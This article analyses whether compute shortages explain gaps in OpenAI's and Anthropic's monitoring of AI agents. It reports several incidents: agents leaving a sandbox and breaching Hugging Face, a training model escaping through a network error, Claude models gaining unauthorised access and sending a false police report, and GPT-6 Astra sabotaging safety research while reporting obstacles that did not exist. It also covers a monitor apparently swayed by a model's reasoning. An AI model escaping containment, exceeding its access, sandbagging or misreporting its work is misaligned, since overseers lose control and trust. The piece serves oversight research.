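OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its new monitors. In that test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Diario TI. The outlet notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the result.

The 30 hours may understate how much warning an alert could have given. According to the technical report's timeline, the agents first connected to the internet after the rebuild at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and the first leak from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after that connection would have come 76 hours before the leak. OpenAI probably counted from a later event, such as an agent taking control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July.

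The replay is weaker evidence about future incidents than about this one. OpenAI had used findings from its investigation to improve its monitors' recall for this type of behaviour. If the replay included those improvements, it partly tested the monitors on behaviour they had been improved to detect.

It also tested whether the monitors would raise an alert, and OpenAI had let the test continue after an alert in June. Most alerts from outside frontier training still have to wait for working hours. If staff had seen the alert after a 16-hour night, they would still have had 14 of the 30 hours left to stop the agents, but after a weekend they would have had none.

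### The September escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* points out that staff could therefore investigate while the run was still going.

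This is the best evidence that the wider monitoring works, because it happened during real training rather than in a reconstruction. The isolation failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, and then resumed with the models cut off from the live internet.

OpenAI has since shortened the delay between an alert and a shutdown. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of an order. A monitor can issue that order automatically, so a shutdown no longer has to wait for a person.

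### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In a separate case, a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

Anthropic had offline monitors for its internal traffic, but they covered only 0.2% of the part where the cybersecurity incidents occurred, according to Diario TI. Diario TI doesn't report that Anthropic gave compute as the reason for the low rate. Still, a developer with free monitoring would have little reason to skip 499 out of 500 requests, so the rate suggests a limited budget of some kind.

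The budget may have limited how much the monitors read about each case more than it limited how many cases they could cover. In this traffic, the monitors read both the prompt and the agent's output. If the monitor had the same token prices as the agent, reading only the agent's output in the million-token job discussed earlier would add about 1% to the cost of running the agent. Anthropic could therefore have afforded a shallow check of every case, though that check might have missed actions that looked suspicious only in context.

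Anthropic responded by widening its monitoring and cutting off live internet access in all internal evaluations. The cutoff takes almost no compute, but it makes some tests less realistic.

### Sorting the causes

No developer appears to have publicly blamed any of these incidents on a shortage of compute. The table groups the causes developers described and includes two cases where compute may have had an indirect effect.

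| Cause | Where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Compute | Possibly OpenAI's decision to rank workloads by risk, and Anthropic's 0.2% sampling rate |
| Scope chosen by perceived risk | The unmonitored ExploitGym evaluations |
| Configuration and engineering gaps | The network error in September, and the eleven months in which Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't check contractors' chats |
| Staff time and judgement | OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and Anthropic's human reviews, which ran days late |
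| Behaviour that monitors don't recognise | GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, and an incident in which Mythos 5's reasoning seemed to persuade the monitor |

External reviews of both companies' monitoring also found gaps in coverage, including in traffic that the companies had meant to monitor.

### The case that cost mattered

If monitoring had been free and easy to install, OpenAI would have had no reason to restrict it to the riskiest work. It used its most powerful model to monitor coding agents, and doing the same for every experiment would have been expensive. OpenAI said the wider monitoring it introduced in August required "meaningful compute", even though the first stage relied on probes, which used little compute.

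The probes still seem to matter for evaluations, the type of work in which the July incident began. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* doesn't list evaluations among the work that skips the probes, so monitoring of evaluations presumably starts with them. A developer without a cheap first stage might have found it much harder to justify monitoring every evaluation.

Engineering time is also scarce, and could have forced OpenAI to choose what to monitor. Even if compute were free, the work of setting up monitoring would limit coverage, because engineers have to connect the monitor to each training and evaluation system, make sure it receives complete transcripts, and direct its alerts to someone who can act on them.

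### The case against

OpenAI expanded its monitoring too quickly for a fixed shortage of chips to be a convincing explanation for the earlier gaps. On 20 July, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. By early August, it had put monitors on all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. On 18 August, it announced that it had extended its monitoring requirement to training and evaluations of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, OpenAI said it monitored every internal deployment of its frontier models that used tools.

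Some of that speed may be misleading. The technical report, published eight days after the August announcement, described OpenAI as still ramping up its monitoring towards the goal of covering all work with tools. OpenAI had also paused many workloads while it improved their security, which left it with less to monitor and probably freed some chips. In an emergency, a company can find compute that it would ordinarily be reluctant to take from research, but that reluctance doesn't mean it couldn't afford the monitoring.

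Monitoring these evaluations would also have been cheap. Outside investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the incident. If each transcript took as much compute as the million-token job, which cost $22.70, a 20% monitoring overhead would have come to about $5,900, or two and a half days of agent use by OpenAI's median researcher. The agents used extremely high reasoning effort, so the real cost could have been much higher, but even 100 times as much would have been about $590,000.

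OpenAI couldn't have known in advance which transcripts to check, so the fairer comparison is with the cost of monitoring all similar work. OpenAI has to weigh that cost against the losses from missing an incident. Its two-week training pause that summer was partly a response to the Hugging Face incident. If a halt of that length leaves chips idle, it wastes as much inference compute as monitoring the same work for 70 days at 20% overhead. Monitoring doesn't always prevent such halts, since OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September even though monitoring had worked.

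Cost probably helps explain why OpenAI ranked its workloads, but a hacking test with reduced safeguards ranked low enough to go unmonitored because OpenAI misjudged its risk. OpenAI could have corrected this by moving some of its existing monitoring from safer work.

### What more monitoring wouldn't have fixed

Staff problems are likely to grow if developers only add monitors, since every new monitor produces more alerts. OpenAI has responded to its failures in May and June by writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. These rules take almost no compute, and they address the decision on 27 June more directly than another monitor would.

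Anthropic's late reviews have been tolerable partly because its models can't yet do enough damage before a review happens. In October, METR judged the risk from misaligned Anthropic models to be low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards. If that is right, a review that comes several days late becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable, even if the monitor catches just as much.

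Interpretability tools played no visible part in the Hugging Face investigation. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report, and he reports that neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query the main model afterwards because OpenAI had quarantined its weights. He also cites a warning from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques work poorly on long tasks by large models. More compute wouldn't have given the investigators access to the model or made the techniques mature.

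A monitor can also miss a problem even when it reads everything. When GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, OpenAI's researchers noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, relays OpenAI's account that the monitors didn't flag this as misalignment and that the chain of thought in most sessions contained no obvious decision to do poor work. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. It may have found the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly.

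OpenAI measured the problem by giving Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capabilities work. The difference appears only across many tasks, because nearly every attempt fails most of the criteria either way. If the criteria were independent, a test would need about 490 of them under each description for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. A developer can afford such a test, but it has to suspect the problem first and design the experiment. Having a monitor read all ordinary sessions, rather than 0.2% of them, wouldn't replace that experiment.
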